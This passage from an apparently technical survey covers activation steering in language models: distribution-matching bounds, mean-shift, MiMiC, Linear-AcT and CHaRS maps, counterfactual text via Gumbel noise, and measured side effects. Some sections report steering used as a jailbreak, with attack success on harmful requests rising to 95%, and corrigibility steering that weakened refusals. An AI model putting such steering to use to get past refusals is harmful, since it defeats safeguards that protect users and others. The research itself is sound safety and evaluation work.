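2. At most a share qₖ of the inputs can therefore start on topic k and stay there. If pₖ is larger than qₖ, at least pₖ − qₖ must leave.
3. Every input starts on only one topic, so adding up these departures counts no input twice.

The share of inputs whose topic changes is therefore at least

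the sum of (pₖ − qₖ) over all topics with pₖ > qₖ, which equals ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

This is the total variation distance between the two sets of topic proportions.

Suppose that 80% of the toxic texts are about politics and 20% about cooking, and that the non-toxic set has the reverse proportions. An exact match must then change the topic of at least 60% of the toxic texts, which is three quarters of the political ones. It could also change the topic of every toxic text, by swapping the two topics. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues guarantees only that at least 14% change in this example. If the two sets have the same proportions, the counting bound is zero, and any share of the texts, from none to all, can change topic, as with the swapped sentences about rain and money.

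Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the corresponding result for two groups of people. If a classifier makes positive predictions equally often in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their true shares of positives. They tested this on US census data by predicting whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the data did. Strong adversarial training narrowed the difference between the predicted shares from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the two error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360, as the theorem would lead one to expect. The theory requires a sum of at least 0.169 after this training, so the classifier also made many errors that matching did not force.

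*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work by showing that useful features cannot match across groups of people both overall and within each outcome. Luo and Ren reached the same conclusion for label shift. For steering, this means that if the activations of toxic and non-toxic texts match exactly overall, they cannot also match within both political texts and cooking texts, unless the activations carry no information about the topic.

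The counting bound weakens when the distributions match imperfectly, as it does in domain adaptation. It also falls by e if c assigns the wrong topic to a fraction e of non-toxic texts.

The bound applies to any attribute, not just topic, and to any combination of attributes. Suppose half the toxic texts are about British politics and half about French cooking, while half the non-toxic texts are about French politics and half about British cooking. Each topic and each country is equally common in both sets, but the sets share no combination of topic and country. An exact match must therefore change either the topic or the country of every text.

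The bound applies only to the topic as c reads it from the single activation that represents each text, such as the last token's. Later layers can also use other tokens' activations, which may still carry the topic, especially if steering leaves many of them unchanged.

### How a mean shift picks up the topic

A mean shift does not match the distributions exactly, but a difference in topics affects it too. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a style part, a topic part and other variation that averages out to the same value in both sets. Then

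μ_Q − μ_P = change of style + (average topic part of the non-toxic set − average topic part of the toxic set).

The engineer wants only the first term. The effect of the second can be seen on a topic axis with politics at +1 and cooking at −1. With the proportions above, the toxic average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the non-toxic average is −0.6, so the shift along this axis is −1.2. This shift moves every political text from 1 to −0.2, on the cooking side of zero.

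Matching the spread as well does not help. Both sets have a variance of 0.64 on the topic axis, so MiMiC makes the same shift if that axis is uncorrelated with the others. If the topic axis is one of the model's coordinates, Linear-AcT sorts the values and fits the line 0.25x − 0.75.

| Map | Politics (+1) goes to | Cooking (−1) goes to | Texts that change side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the fewest changes | +1 for a quarter of texts, −1 for the rest | −1 | 60% |
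| Mean shift or MiMiC | −0.2 | −2.2 | 80% |
| Linear-AcT | −0.5 | −1 | 80% |

The simpler maps do more damage here than the best exact match because they treat all political texts alike. The mean shift also pushes cooking texts far beyond where unsteered cooking texts lie.

With a milder imbalance, the mean shift makes fewer errors than an exact match. If the proportions are 70% to 30%, an exact match must still change the topic of 40% of the texts. The mean shift is now −0.8 and leaves political texts at 0.2, so none cross to the other side. It avoids the errors because it does not match the target, which has no texts at 0.2. Applying a correction at lower strength helps in the same way. In the 80% to 20% example, half of the mean shift leaves political texts at 0.4, and half of the Linear-AcT correction leaves them at 0.25.

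The unwanted term is zero if the two sets contain topics in the same proportions, even if some topics are more common than others. Two prompts on the same topic in each pair ensure this. Pairs can therefore help contrastive activation addition, even though re-pairing the same prompts would not change its vector.

### Steering vectors that captured the wrong difference

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this problem deliberately. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model must include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Each concept's steering vector was its average activation minus the average over all the concepts.

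One data set had the natural mixture of topics, and another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed data, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the component along the topic direction brought the score back up to 0.583.

The recovery is strong evidence that the topic component caused the fall, but weaker evidence that answers changed their subject, because the score combines three ratings. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic direction has a component of only 0.53 perpendicular to it, so the vector may also have pushed the model less strongly towards the concept.

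Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering, which, unlike deleting the topic direction, doesn't require topic labels. It measures how far each concept's activations spread from a common centre, and keeps only the part of the steering vector along directions where the target concept spreads more than the others. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The method uses the other concepts' activations to identify unwanted directions. If a topic occurred only in texts about the target concept, the other activations would hardly vary along the topic's direction, so the method would tend to keep it.

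*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a similar confusion that nobody introduced deliberately. Yuan and Vlachos studied a small Llama model that failed to recognise contradictions. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on successes and failures. But the model had almost always answered "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed, so the vector mainly captured which answer the model gave.

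When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on the types of question that the model got wrong, accuracy on them rose to 100%. This gain did not show that steering had repaired the model's reasoning. When they added the vector on questions that the model already answered correctly, where the right answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now labelled valid inferences as contradictions. They suggest, among other remedies, balancing the two answers within the sets of successes and failures.

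Engineers must know which attribute to choose, whether they balance it or protect it directly. Holstege and colleagues use direct protection in erasure. Their method removes all linear information about one concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a chosen label exactly unchanged. This is impossible if the concept and the label correlate with the activations along exactly the same direction. The guarantee covers only the chosen label, so other content can still change.

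### What affine maps rule out

If a map only has to match the activation distributions exactly, it can swap any two equally weighted parts of the population. A mean shift preserves every difference between activations, so it cannot make such swaps. Any topic error it introduces is the same vector for every input, which is why Xenos and colleagues could remove it with a single correction.

MiMiC multiplies the difference between two activations by the matrix W. If the covariance matrices have full rank, W is positive definite, which means that

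d · Wd > 0 for every non-zero difference d.

The steered difference Wd therefore points less than 90 degrees away from the original d. This rules out a map like 3 − x, which reverses every difference.

It does not protect the order of inputs along every axis. Take the earlier example in which two coordinates have variance 1 in both populations but a correlation of 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. With both means at zero, MiMiC is

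(x₁, x₂) → (5x₁/3 − 4x₂/3, −4x₁/3 + 5x₂/3).

Suppose a map sends (0.5, 1) to (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, −1). If later layers read the topic from the first coordinate, these two inputs would exchange topics. Linear-AcT preserves the order of inputs within each coordinate, but later layers combine coordinates, and scaling the coordinates by different amounts can reverse which of two inputs has the larger combined value. For example, if Linear-AcT triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged, it sends (2, 1) to (2, 3) and leaves (0, 0) in place. The first coordinate minus the second then changes from 1 to −1 for the first input and stays at 0 for the other, so their order reverses.

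These formulas also avoid the randomness that starting weights introduce in CycleGAN, so MiMiC returns the same map each time for the same data. That map may still be wrong. For the two bell curves, a mean shift and MiMiC would both give x + 3 even if 3 − x paired the inputs with their true counterparts. The automorphism argument is therefore a reason to check an affine steering map against known counterparts, but it does not predict that the map will scramble the inputs.

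### Sentiment in two dialects

Singh and colleagues varied the imbalance in sentiment between two sets of tweets in steps. One set was in African-American English and the other in Standard American English, and they used emojis to infer whether each tweet was positive or negative. Every version of the data had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and equal numbers with each sentiment. Across the versions, the share of positive tweets rose from 50% to 95% in African-American English and fell from 50% to 5% in Standard American English.

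They then steered the Llama 2 activations of the Standard American tweets towards those of the African-American tweets and used a linear classifier to predict sentiment. In this experiment, dialect is the style and sentiment is the content. The last column of the table uses Zhao and Gordon's theorem to give the highest accuracy any classifier could reach if the activations of the two dialects matched exactly.

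| Positive share in African-American English | Accuracy before steering | Mean shift | MiMiC | Limit under an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 60% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 90% |
| 70% | 86.3% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 60% |
| 95% | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55% |

These accuracies come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for the same experiment: a fall from 75.9% to 75.1% with balanced data, and an accuracy of 63.5% at 95%. It describes the effect on accuracy as moderate but doesn't give the accuracy before steering at 95%. In the appendix, that accuracy is 90.7%, and steering lowered it by 26 percentage points.

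The limit assumes that the test tweets have the same proportions as the training tweets. The rise in accuracy before steering supports this assumption, since a classifier that used dialect as a clue to sentiment would gain from it only if the test tweets had the same imbalance. At 80% and above, accuracy after steering is higher than an exact match would allow, so the match must have been imperfect, which is unsurprising for maps that adjust only means and covariances.

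A more innocent explanation for the fall is that the classifier may have relied on dialect, and steering merely removed this clue. At 95%, guessing "positive" for every African-American tweet and "negative" for every other would be right 95% of the time. How much of the fall this could explain depends on whether Singh and colleagues refitted the classifier after steering. They did in their experiment on professions, but they do not say whether they did here.

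If they refitted it, accuracy without the clue should have been roughly 84.5%, its level with balanced data, where dialect doesn't predict sentiment. The lost clue would then account for about 6 of the 26 points.

If they kept the original classifier, its true positive rates (the shares of positive and of negative tweets it identified correctly) show how much it relied on dialect. A classifier that used dialect alone would have a gap of 1 between the dialects, but the gap at 95% was 0.193 (the root mean square over the two sentiments). If steering had only made the classifier treat Standard American tweets as it already treated African-American ones, accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points with an equal gap for both sentiments, and by at most 13 otherwise.

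On either reading, the loss of the clue explains at most half of the fall in accuracy. The most likely cause of the rest is that steering moved mostly negative tweets towards a population of mostly positive ones, and so changed their apparent sentiment along with their dialect. When the imbalance was small, at 60%, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points with the mean shift and 1.8 with MiMiC.

The experiment's main measure of success was the gap in true positive rates. At 95%, the gap fell from 0.193 to 0.069 with the mean shift and to 0.086 with MiMiC, so the steering worked by that measure.

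## Tests on individual texts

A sentiment or profession label records only one fact about a text. Reading the text before and after steering would reveal much more, but nobody can read an edited activation, which is a list of numbers. Researchers have therefore turned edited vectors back into words. A language model also usually writes different texts when run twice on the same prompt, even without steering, so researchers have made its random choices repeatable.

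### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level covers association, or which things occur together. The second covers interventions, such as what share of a model's outputs would be toxic if an engineer steered it. The highest covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as what the model would have written under steering, given that it wrote a particular text without steering. Answers to questions about interventions are not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

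Suppose a model chooses its topic by tossing a fair coin, with heads for rain and tails for money, and steering makes its language formal. In one version of the model, the coin has the same meaning after steering. In another, steering reverses it, so heads leads to a text about money. Both versions write about rain half the time, with or without steering, so an experimenter who ran them thousands of times would get the same counts from each. But under steering, the coin toss that produced a casual text about rain would have produced a formal text about rain in the first version and a formal text about money in the second. The versions therefore produce the same distribution of texts under every intervention but differ on every counterfactual about an individual text. The first corresponds to the right pairing of the four sentences about rain and money, and the second to the swapped pairing,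 with the coin toss in place of the input.

Comparing individual texts under steering involves an ambiguity beyond the choice of map. Once an engineer has chosen a map T, its effect on a given activation can be calculated. But the text the model then writes depends on random sampling, so even a single prompt has one population of possible texts without steering and another with it. Someone has to decide which steered text to pair with a given unsteered one. The pair then shows what steering did, but whether the steered text is the right counterpart remains a separate judgement.

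### Turning an edited vector back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, avoided the sampling problem by starting from finished texts. They used the same collection of biographies as the profession experiments, and proceeded as follows:

1. The embedding model GTR turns a biography into a single vector, the average of its token vectors in the last layer.
2. A map such as MiMiC or LEACE edits the vector to change or remove the gender.
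3. An inverter, a network trained to recover texts from their vectors, turns the edited vector into a new biography.

The inverter uses two networks. The first guesses the text from its vector alone. The second takes that guess, the guess's vector, the original text's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and produces a better guess. It can repeat this step many times.

The inverter paraphrases and sometimes changes numbers and places. Avitan and colleagues therefore also put each biography through the encoder and the inverter without any edit. Any difference between the original and this reconstruction comes from the inverter. Differences between the reconstruction and the edited version probably come from the edit, although the inverter may also be less accurate on a vector that no real text produced.

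The inverter's errors are large enough to matter. A classifier trained on the original biographies predicted professions with 86.4% accuracy, while one trained on the unedited reconstructions reached 81.5%. The reconstructions were also more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 18.2 against 22.6 under the language model Mistral 7B. After the MiMiC edit, perplexity was almost unchanged at 18.3. This is good evidence that the edited text is fluent, but a biography could be about as fluent if the edit had changed the person's career.

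Five people then judged the gender of the person described, in 100 pairs of texts for each kind of edit:

| Edit | Version | Judged male | Judged female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, male to female | Original | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| | Edited | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| MiMiC, female to male | Original | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| | Edited | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| LEACE, men's biographies | Original | 92% | 5% | 3% |
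| | Edited | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| LEACE, women's biographies | Original | 85% female, 11% male | | 4% |
| | Edited | 66% | 26% | 8% |

MiMiC changed the gender most of the time. After LEACE erasure, readers judged 64% of the men's biographies and 66% of the women's to be about men, so the two groups had become nearly indistinguishable, which is the goal of erasure. But very few individual texts became neutral, and most of the women's biographies became biographies of men. A short English biography usually contains "he" or "she", and the inverter had to produce one or the other.

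The readers also compared each edited text with the original for readability and grammar. For women's biographies that MiMiC had moved towards men's, readers preferred the original's grammar in 37 pairs and the edited text's in 6, and found no difference in 57. Avitan and colleagues report no significant loss of grammar. But they tested whether readers preferred the original more than half the time, which counts every tie as evidence against a loss. When readers had a preference, they chose the original 86% of the time. The inverter caused some of that loss, since readers compared the edited text with the original and not with the unedited reconstruction.

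Nobody asked the readers whether the second text kept the content of the first, so their ratings could miss large changes. In one worked example from their instructions, a man who advises clients on estates, trusts and wills becomes a woman who assists them in "a variety of medical matters", including elder care and medical malpractice. The sample answer is that the two texts are equally readable and grammatical.

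### A lawyer, a paediatrician and a nurse

The paper opens with the biography of a Florida lawyer who represents clients on "a variety of different issues". After MiMiC moves the biography from male to female, the lawyer becomes "Ms." and practises in labour and employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. MiMiC+, a variant that pushes the vector further along the difference of means, produces a lawyer who practises in "all areas of family law", including child custody.

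This example cannot establish that steering introduced the mention of family law, because it compares the edited text with the original and includes no unedited reconstruction. The lawyer's award also moved from 2017–2018 to 2016, a change unrelated to gender and of a kind the inverter typically makes. The inverter may have invented the practice areas too.

Elsewhere Avitan and colleagues print edited texts beside unedited reconstructions, and these pairs are better evidence:

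| Direction | Reconstruction without an edit | After MiMiC |
|---|---|---|
| Male to female | A doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics | A doctor certified by an academy of nurse practitioners |
| Male to female | A business researcher interested in process innovation, data mining, information security and healthcare operations | A business researcher interested in healthcare operations, e-health, innovation and patient satisfaction |
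| Female to male | A nurse with a master's degree in nursing | A nurse with a master's degree in cardiology, still called "she" |

In the last pair, the edit left the gender alone and changed the degree.

The details in these biographies have shifted towards work that is more common, or more stereotypical, for the target gender, rather than changing at random. Men and women are unevenly distributed across the professions in this collection, so MiMiC captures some of that difference, just as a steering vector for toxicity can capture a difference in topic. A user may want to change the pronoun and keep the career, but the two groups' averages do not determine how to do that.

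To see whether the drift went beyond a few examples, Avitan and colleagues counted words in 7,578 men's and 6,982 women's biographies. They ranked each word by

log (frequency in the edited texts / frequency in the unedited reconstructions).

Dividing by the reconstructions removes the inverter's usual effect on each word. Pronouns, titles and first names were among the words that changed most, as they should. But when the edit went from male to female, "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" also became more common, and "prof", "enterprise" and "hardware" became less common. "Ms" often replaced "Dr." in the biographies of doctors. When the edit went from female to male, "developer" and "managers" became more common, and "classrooms" and "caring" became less common.

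Ranking words by ratio favours rare words, and a word needed only five occurrences to qualify. The lists therefore contain some obvious noise, such as "kau" and "1003021313", and any single word is weak evidence. But so many of the occupational terms moved in the stereotypical direction that chance is a less likely explanation. Word counts still only describe the biographies as a group, so they cannot show whether "developer" became more common because a teacher's biography now describes a developer or because a developer's biography now mentions the job twice.

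Avitan and colleagues also added the edited biographies to the training data of a profession classifier. With MiMiC, the gap between the genders fell from 14.3 to 12.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.1%. This is useful for fairness, but it is weak evidence that the edits preserved professions. The original biographies were still in the training data, and the classifier could have learned the right answers from them alone.

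### Replaying the model's random choices

Inversion starts from a vector that summarises a finished text, whereas steering usually acts while a model is generating text. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) therefore constructed pairs by holding the sampling noise fixed instead.

At each step, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ_v, called a logit, and the probability of choosing v is proportional to exp(ℓ_v). The Gumbel-max trick is one way to make this choice. It draws an independent random number g_v for every token from the Gumbel distribution (take u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u)), and picks the token with the largest value of

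ℓ_v + g_v.

The resulting tokens have exactly the right probabilities. As *Gumbel Machine* (2026) points out, the trick also separates the randomness from the model, so one can store the noise and use it again. A text and its steered version then form a pair:

1. The unmodified model writes a text, and a program records the noise at every position. For a text that already exists, the program instead samples noise values under which the model would have written exactly that text.
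2. An engineer steers or edits the model, which changes the logits.
3. The modified model writes from the same prompt, with the recorded noise added to its new logits.

Others have used the trick to study changes in the prompt. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) ask how a story about a Captain Lyra would have gone if the model had named her Maeve. *Gumbel Machine* is about generating a version of a piece of student writing that would earn a different score but otherwise stay close to the original.

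For example, suppose the next word is "Paris" with probability 80% and "Rome" with probability 20%, and steering makes them equally likely. Two independent runs, one with steering and one without, would produce different words half the time. With shared noise, the word changes only 30% of the time, always from "Paris" to "Rome". This is the minimum needed to lower the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 50%.

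More generally, at a given position after the same preceding text, the replay can replace a token a with a token b only if steering raised b's logit by more than a's. Write ℓ′ for the logits after steering. Since a won before and b wins afterwards,

ℓ_a + g_a > ℓ_b + g_b and ℓ′_b + g_b > ℓ′_a + g_a.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves ℓ′_b − ℓ_b > ℓ′_a − ℓ_a. If the logits do not change, the replay reproduces the text word for word, so sampling variation alone cannot create a difference.

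Edit distance compares the two texts in a pair by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. It is easiest to interpret for knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change a single fact. If an engineer edits a model to place the Louvre in Rome, for instance, a text on an unrelated subject should stay the same, so any difference in that text is a side effect.

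For MiMiC and truthfulness steering, an edit distance is harder to interpret because some of the change is intended. Changing "surgeon" to "nurse" adds no more to the distance than changing "he" to "she" or substituting a harmless synonym. Someone still has to compare the texts in each pair to find lost content.

### What the replay depends on

One objection to this method is that a mild intervention can produce a long text that differs nearly everywhere from the unsteered version, because each altered token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Suppose steering changes the next token 2% of the time while the two texts are still identical. A continuation of 25 tokens then has a 60% chance of staying unchanged, and one of 100 tokens has only a 13% chance. After the first difference, the stored noise acts on different sentences. If one version has used an extra word, the noise is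 also misaligned with the text by one position.

The accumulated difference is real, since a reader of the steered text would see it. But it depends heavily on the length of the text, so it is a poor measure of how much steering disturbed any one choice. The position of the first difference would be more informative.

A more basic objection concerns the noise itself. The Gumbel-max trick is only one of many rules that produce the right probabilities. Another is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a single random number, and choose the token on whose stretch it falls. Consider three possible next words, laid out in this order:

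| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After steering | 25% | 25% | 50% |

With Gumbel noise, the word changes in 30% of texts, and 80% of the texts that had "London" keep it. With the single random number, the word changes in 50% of texts, and none of the texts that had "London" keep it. Pearl's distinction applies to this measurement too, because the two rules give the same probabilities as each other both before and after steering, so running the model cannot show which answer is right.

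Unlike the single-number rule, the Gumbel rule guarantees that a new token replaces the old one only if steering favoured the new token over the old. This makes it a sensible convention, like least movement in optimal transport, but not a fact about the model. Some conclusions hold under any rule. In this example, the probability of "Paris" falls by 25 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the texts must change.

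### Side effects prompt by prompt, 2025 and 2026

Neither objection arises if one compares logits and not sampled texts, since the same prompt always gives the same logits. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B, an older model. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, and computed for every question

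logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer,

once with steering and once without. They also tried seven formats for the training prompts. With each format, steering raised the difference on average. But it lowered the difference for about a third of the individual questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on particular inputs. The same vector was added to every activation, so its effect on the later layers must depend on the question. Steering was more reliable where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. However, these results cover only the behaviour that steering was meant to change, so they don't show whether it preserved the rest of the content. Braun and colleagues were also unsure whether their findings would apply to maps like MiMiC.

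*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* studies unintended changes in three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each steered behaviour, a model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times at each strength. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and readiness to admit uncertainty. For each prompt, a straight line fitted to the scores gave the effect of steering on each behaviour.

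Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Much of this was a single pattern of answers becoming more elaborate or more terse. The two effects within a pair could also have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

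The published effects are averages over the 96 prompts, so they can hide effects on individual prompts. If steering raised a score on half the prompts and lowered it equally on the other half, the average effect would be zero. The significance test also divides the average by a measure of how much the effect varies between prompts, so large effects in opposite directions make a side effect less likely to be counted. There are probably more side effects on individual prompts than the published results show. Most of the scored behaviours also concern how an answer is written, so the facts in an answer could change without affecting any of the 67 scores.

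*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares activation steering with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. On both models tested, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had greater side effects overall. The paper combines side effects on language quality, ability at other tasks, and safety and reliability into one score. This score is a reasonable basis for choosing a method, but it cannot show which texts lost their content.

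Safety gives a clearer view of individual inputs, because the right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered three models towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, and then sent them 1,073 harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with similar requests grouped so that each group counts equally:

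| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | The same, with STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44% | 45.85% | 14.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16% | 25.82% | 14.41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92% | 32.77% | 12.29% |

These are also averages, but every column uses the same requests, so they set a lower bound on the number of individual changes. On Gemma-3-4B, steering must have turned failed attacks into successful ones for at least 34% of the requests, by this weighting. The figure is higher if steering also made the model refuse some requests it had previously answered.

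Supervised transcoder replacement (STR) reduces the damage by replacing one component of the steered layer with a trained substitute. During training, Yu and colleagues steer the model on a separate set of harmful requests and penalise any difference between its next-token probabilities and those of the original model on the same request. Unlike distribution matching, this penalty compares each output with the correct output for that input. The original model can supply the correct output because steering should leave the response to a harmful request unchanged. When the style of a text is supposed to change, the correct output has to come from another source because the original model's output is no longer correct.

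## Maps that move different activations differently, 2025 to 2026

Toxicity takes several forms, such as insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on particular groups. A single vector moves all activations the same way, which may work for some forms but not others if their activations lie in different regions. Several recent methods therefore make the change depend on the activation. They can match the target population more closely than a mean shift, but they must first specify which part of the source goes to which part of the target.

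### CHaRS: pairing clusters by distance

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, divided both populations into clusters and paired the clusters. Their method, CHaRS, works as follows:

1. Split the source activations into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. Cluster i has centre aᵢ and contains a share pᵢ of the source. Do the same for the target, where cluster j has centre bⱼ and share qⱼ.
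2. Find the coupling π between source and target clusters that minimises Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ. The first term favours pairs of clusters whose centres are close. The second, called entropic regularisation, spreads each source cluster over several target clusters, and does so more strongly when λ is large.
3. Give each source cluster a displacement, which runs from its centre to the average of the target centres, weighted by the coupling: Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ.
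4. While the model runs, replace each activation h with h + α Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ. Here α is the steering strength, and the weights wᵢ(h) add up to 1. A cluster gets more weight if it is large or close to h.

CHaRS is a mean shift when each side has one cluster. When there are more clusters, it pairs them by distance alone, so it can make the same swaps as ordinary optimal transport, but with whole clusters at once.

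Abdullaev and colleagues compared three pairing rules in a jailbreaking test, where steering makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. With five clusters on Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of attacks succeeded with optimal transport, 77% with nearest-neighbour pairing and 42% with uniform pairing. When each rule used its best number of clusters, the success rates were 95%, 94% and 88%, compared with 91% for a single vector. The difference between the top two rules in that comparison is one prompt out of 104. These success rates also don't measure whether the paired clusters had similar content.

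For Gemma2-9B, the paper gives ten source clusters of harmful requests hand-written labels such as malware, violence and fraud. But all four examples in the fraud cluster begin with "Outline", and all four in the deception cluster begin with "Write a", so the clusters may reflect the form of a request as much as its subject. The paper has no similar list for the harmless clusters and doesn't report which harmless cluster each harmful one was matched to.

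The image experiments test content more directly. Abdullaev and colleagues showed 44 people pairs of images, one steered by CHaRS and one by Linear-AcT, and asked which fitted the original caption better. They chose the CHaRS image in 60% of comparisons for a cyberpunk style and 63% for a sketch style. Participants judged each image against its own caption, but only relative to another steered image. In one of the paper's examples of preserved meaning, steering replaced the horses in a street scene with cars. Abdullaev and colleagues call these "functionally equivalent modes of transportation", but a user who had asked for horses would probably see a change of content.

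### The average move is the same for every pairing

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, asked what the pairing of clusters adds to a mean shift. On average it adds nothing. Makarov proved that for every coupling π,

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = μ_Q − μ_P,

where μ_P and μ_Q are again the average source and target activations. The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiply each displacement by its cluster's share and add them up. The factor pᵢ cancels 1/pᵢ, which leaves Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ.
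2. Add over the source clusters first. Column j of a coupling adds up to qⱼ, so the first part becomes Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ, and the coupling has disappeared.
3. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, average to the mean of the whole population. The result is therefore μ_Q − μ_P.

Suppose 75% of toxic texts are about politics, with activations centred on 0, and 25% are about cooking, with activations centred on 4. The non-toxic texts have the same proportions, with politics centred on 3 and cooking on 9. The toxic mean is 1 and the non-toxic mean is 4.5, so a mean shift adds 3.5 to every toxic activation.

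| Pairing | Politics centre (0) goes to | Cooking centre (4) goes to | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 3 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Crossed, as far as the sizes allow | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Each cluster spread over both targets | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The crossed pairing reverses the order of the topics and the spread-out pairing merges them, but the average move is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how the activations are paired. For the same reason, shuffling the training pairs did not change the contrastive activation addition vector.

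An individual activation receives the mixture Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ. Subtracting the identity from this mixture gives

move of h − (μ_Q − μ_P) = Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

The pairing therefore affects an activation only to the extent that its weights differ from the cluster sizes. If the weights in the example are 77% and 23% instead of 75% and 25%, the activation moves by 3.46 under the same-topic pairing and by 3.62 under the crossed one, both close to the mean shift of 3.5.

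Makarov found that the released CHaRS code for reducing toxicity works in almost exactly this range. The code clusters activations averaged over whole texts, and the four centres lie close together and far from any single token. Each token is therefore about equally far from all four, and its weights typically differ from the cluster sizes by only 1.6% to 2.6%. The average move differs from the mean shift by at most 2.7% of the mean shift's length.

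### Eight equivalence tests

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on toxicity against Linear-AcT, but not against a mean shift. On Gemma2-2B, 0.53% of outputs were toxic with CHaRS and 0.67% with Linear-AcT, and the spreads of the two results overlapped. The gains were bigger on two larger models.

Makarov ran the released code on Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, and compared CHaRS with a mean shift applied at every layer. Under each method, the models continued the same 3,000 prompts, all at least moderately toxic. Makarov used equivalence tests because an ordinary test may find no difference only because it has too little data. In an equivalence test, two methods count as equivalent only if the 90% interval for their relative difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. The margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

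| Model and strength | Difference in toxicity | 90% interval | Difference in perplexity | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.5 | −1.6% | −5.0% to +1.9% | −0.1% | −0.6% to +0.4% |
| Gemma, 1 | −0.8% | −5.6% to +3.9% | −0.3% | −0.9% to +0.3% |
| Granite, 0.5 | +3.1% | −0.1% to +6.3% | −0.2% | −0.9% to +0.4% |
| Granite, 1 | +1.2% | −3.1% to +5.7% | +0.2% | −0.6% to +0.9% |

All eight intervals lie within the margins. The intervals allow for the choice of prompts but not for differences between fits, because Makarov fitted each method once.

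These are population averages, but Makarov also compared outputs prompt by prompt. The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause differences. When steering acted on a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the mean shift produced identical continuations for 54% of prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

Makarov did not test jailbreaking, so the results do not extend to it. For that task, Abdullaev and colleagues clustered last tokens rather than text averages. When Makarov fitted CHaRS to last tokens for the toxicity task, it did beat the corresponding mean shift on Granite at strength 3, leaving 34% less toxicity.

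### A selective map and a nearly constant one

Makarov used the identity to build a version of CHaRS whose weights do differ from the cluster sizes. This selective map uses 32 clusters of individual tokens. Its weights fall off quickly with distance, so the nearest clusters mainly determine how each token moves. Its λ is small, so each source cluster goes to only about two target clusters.

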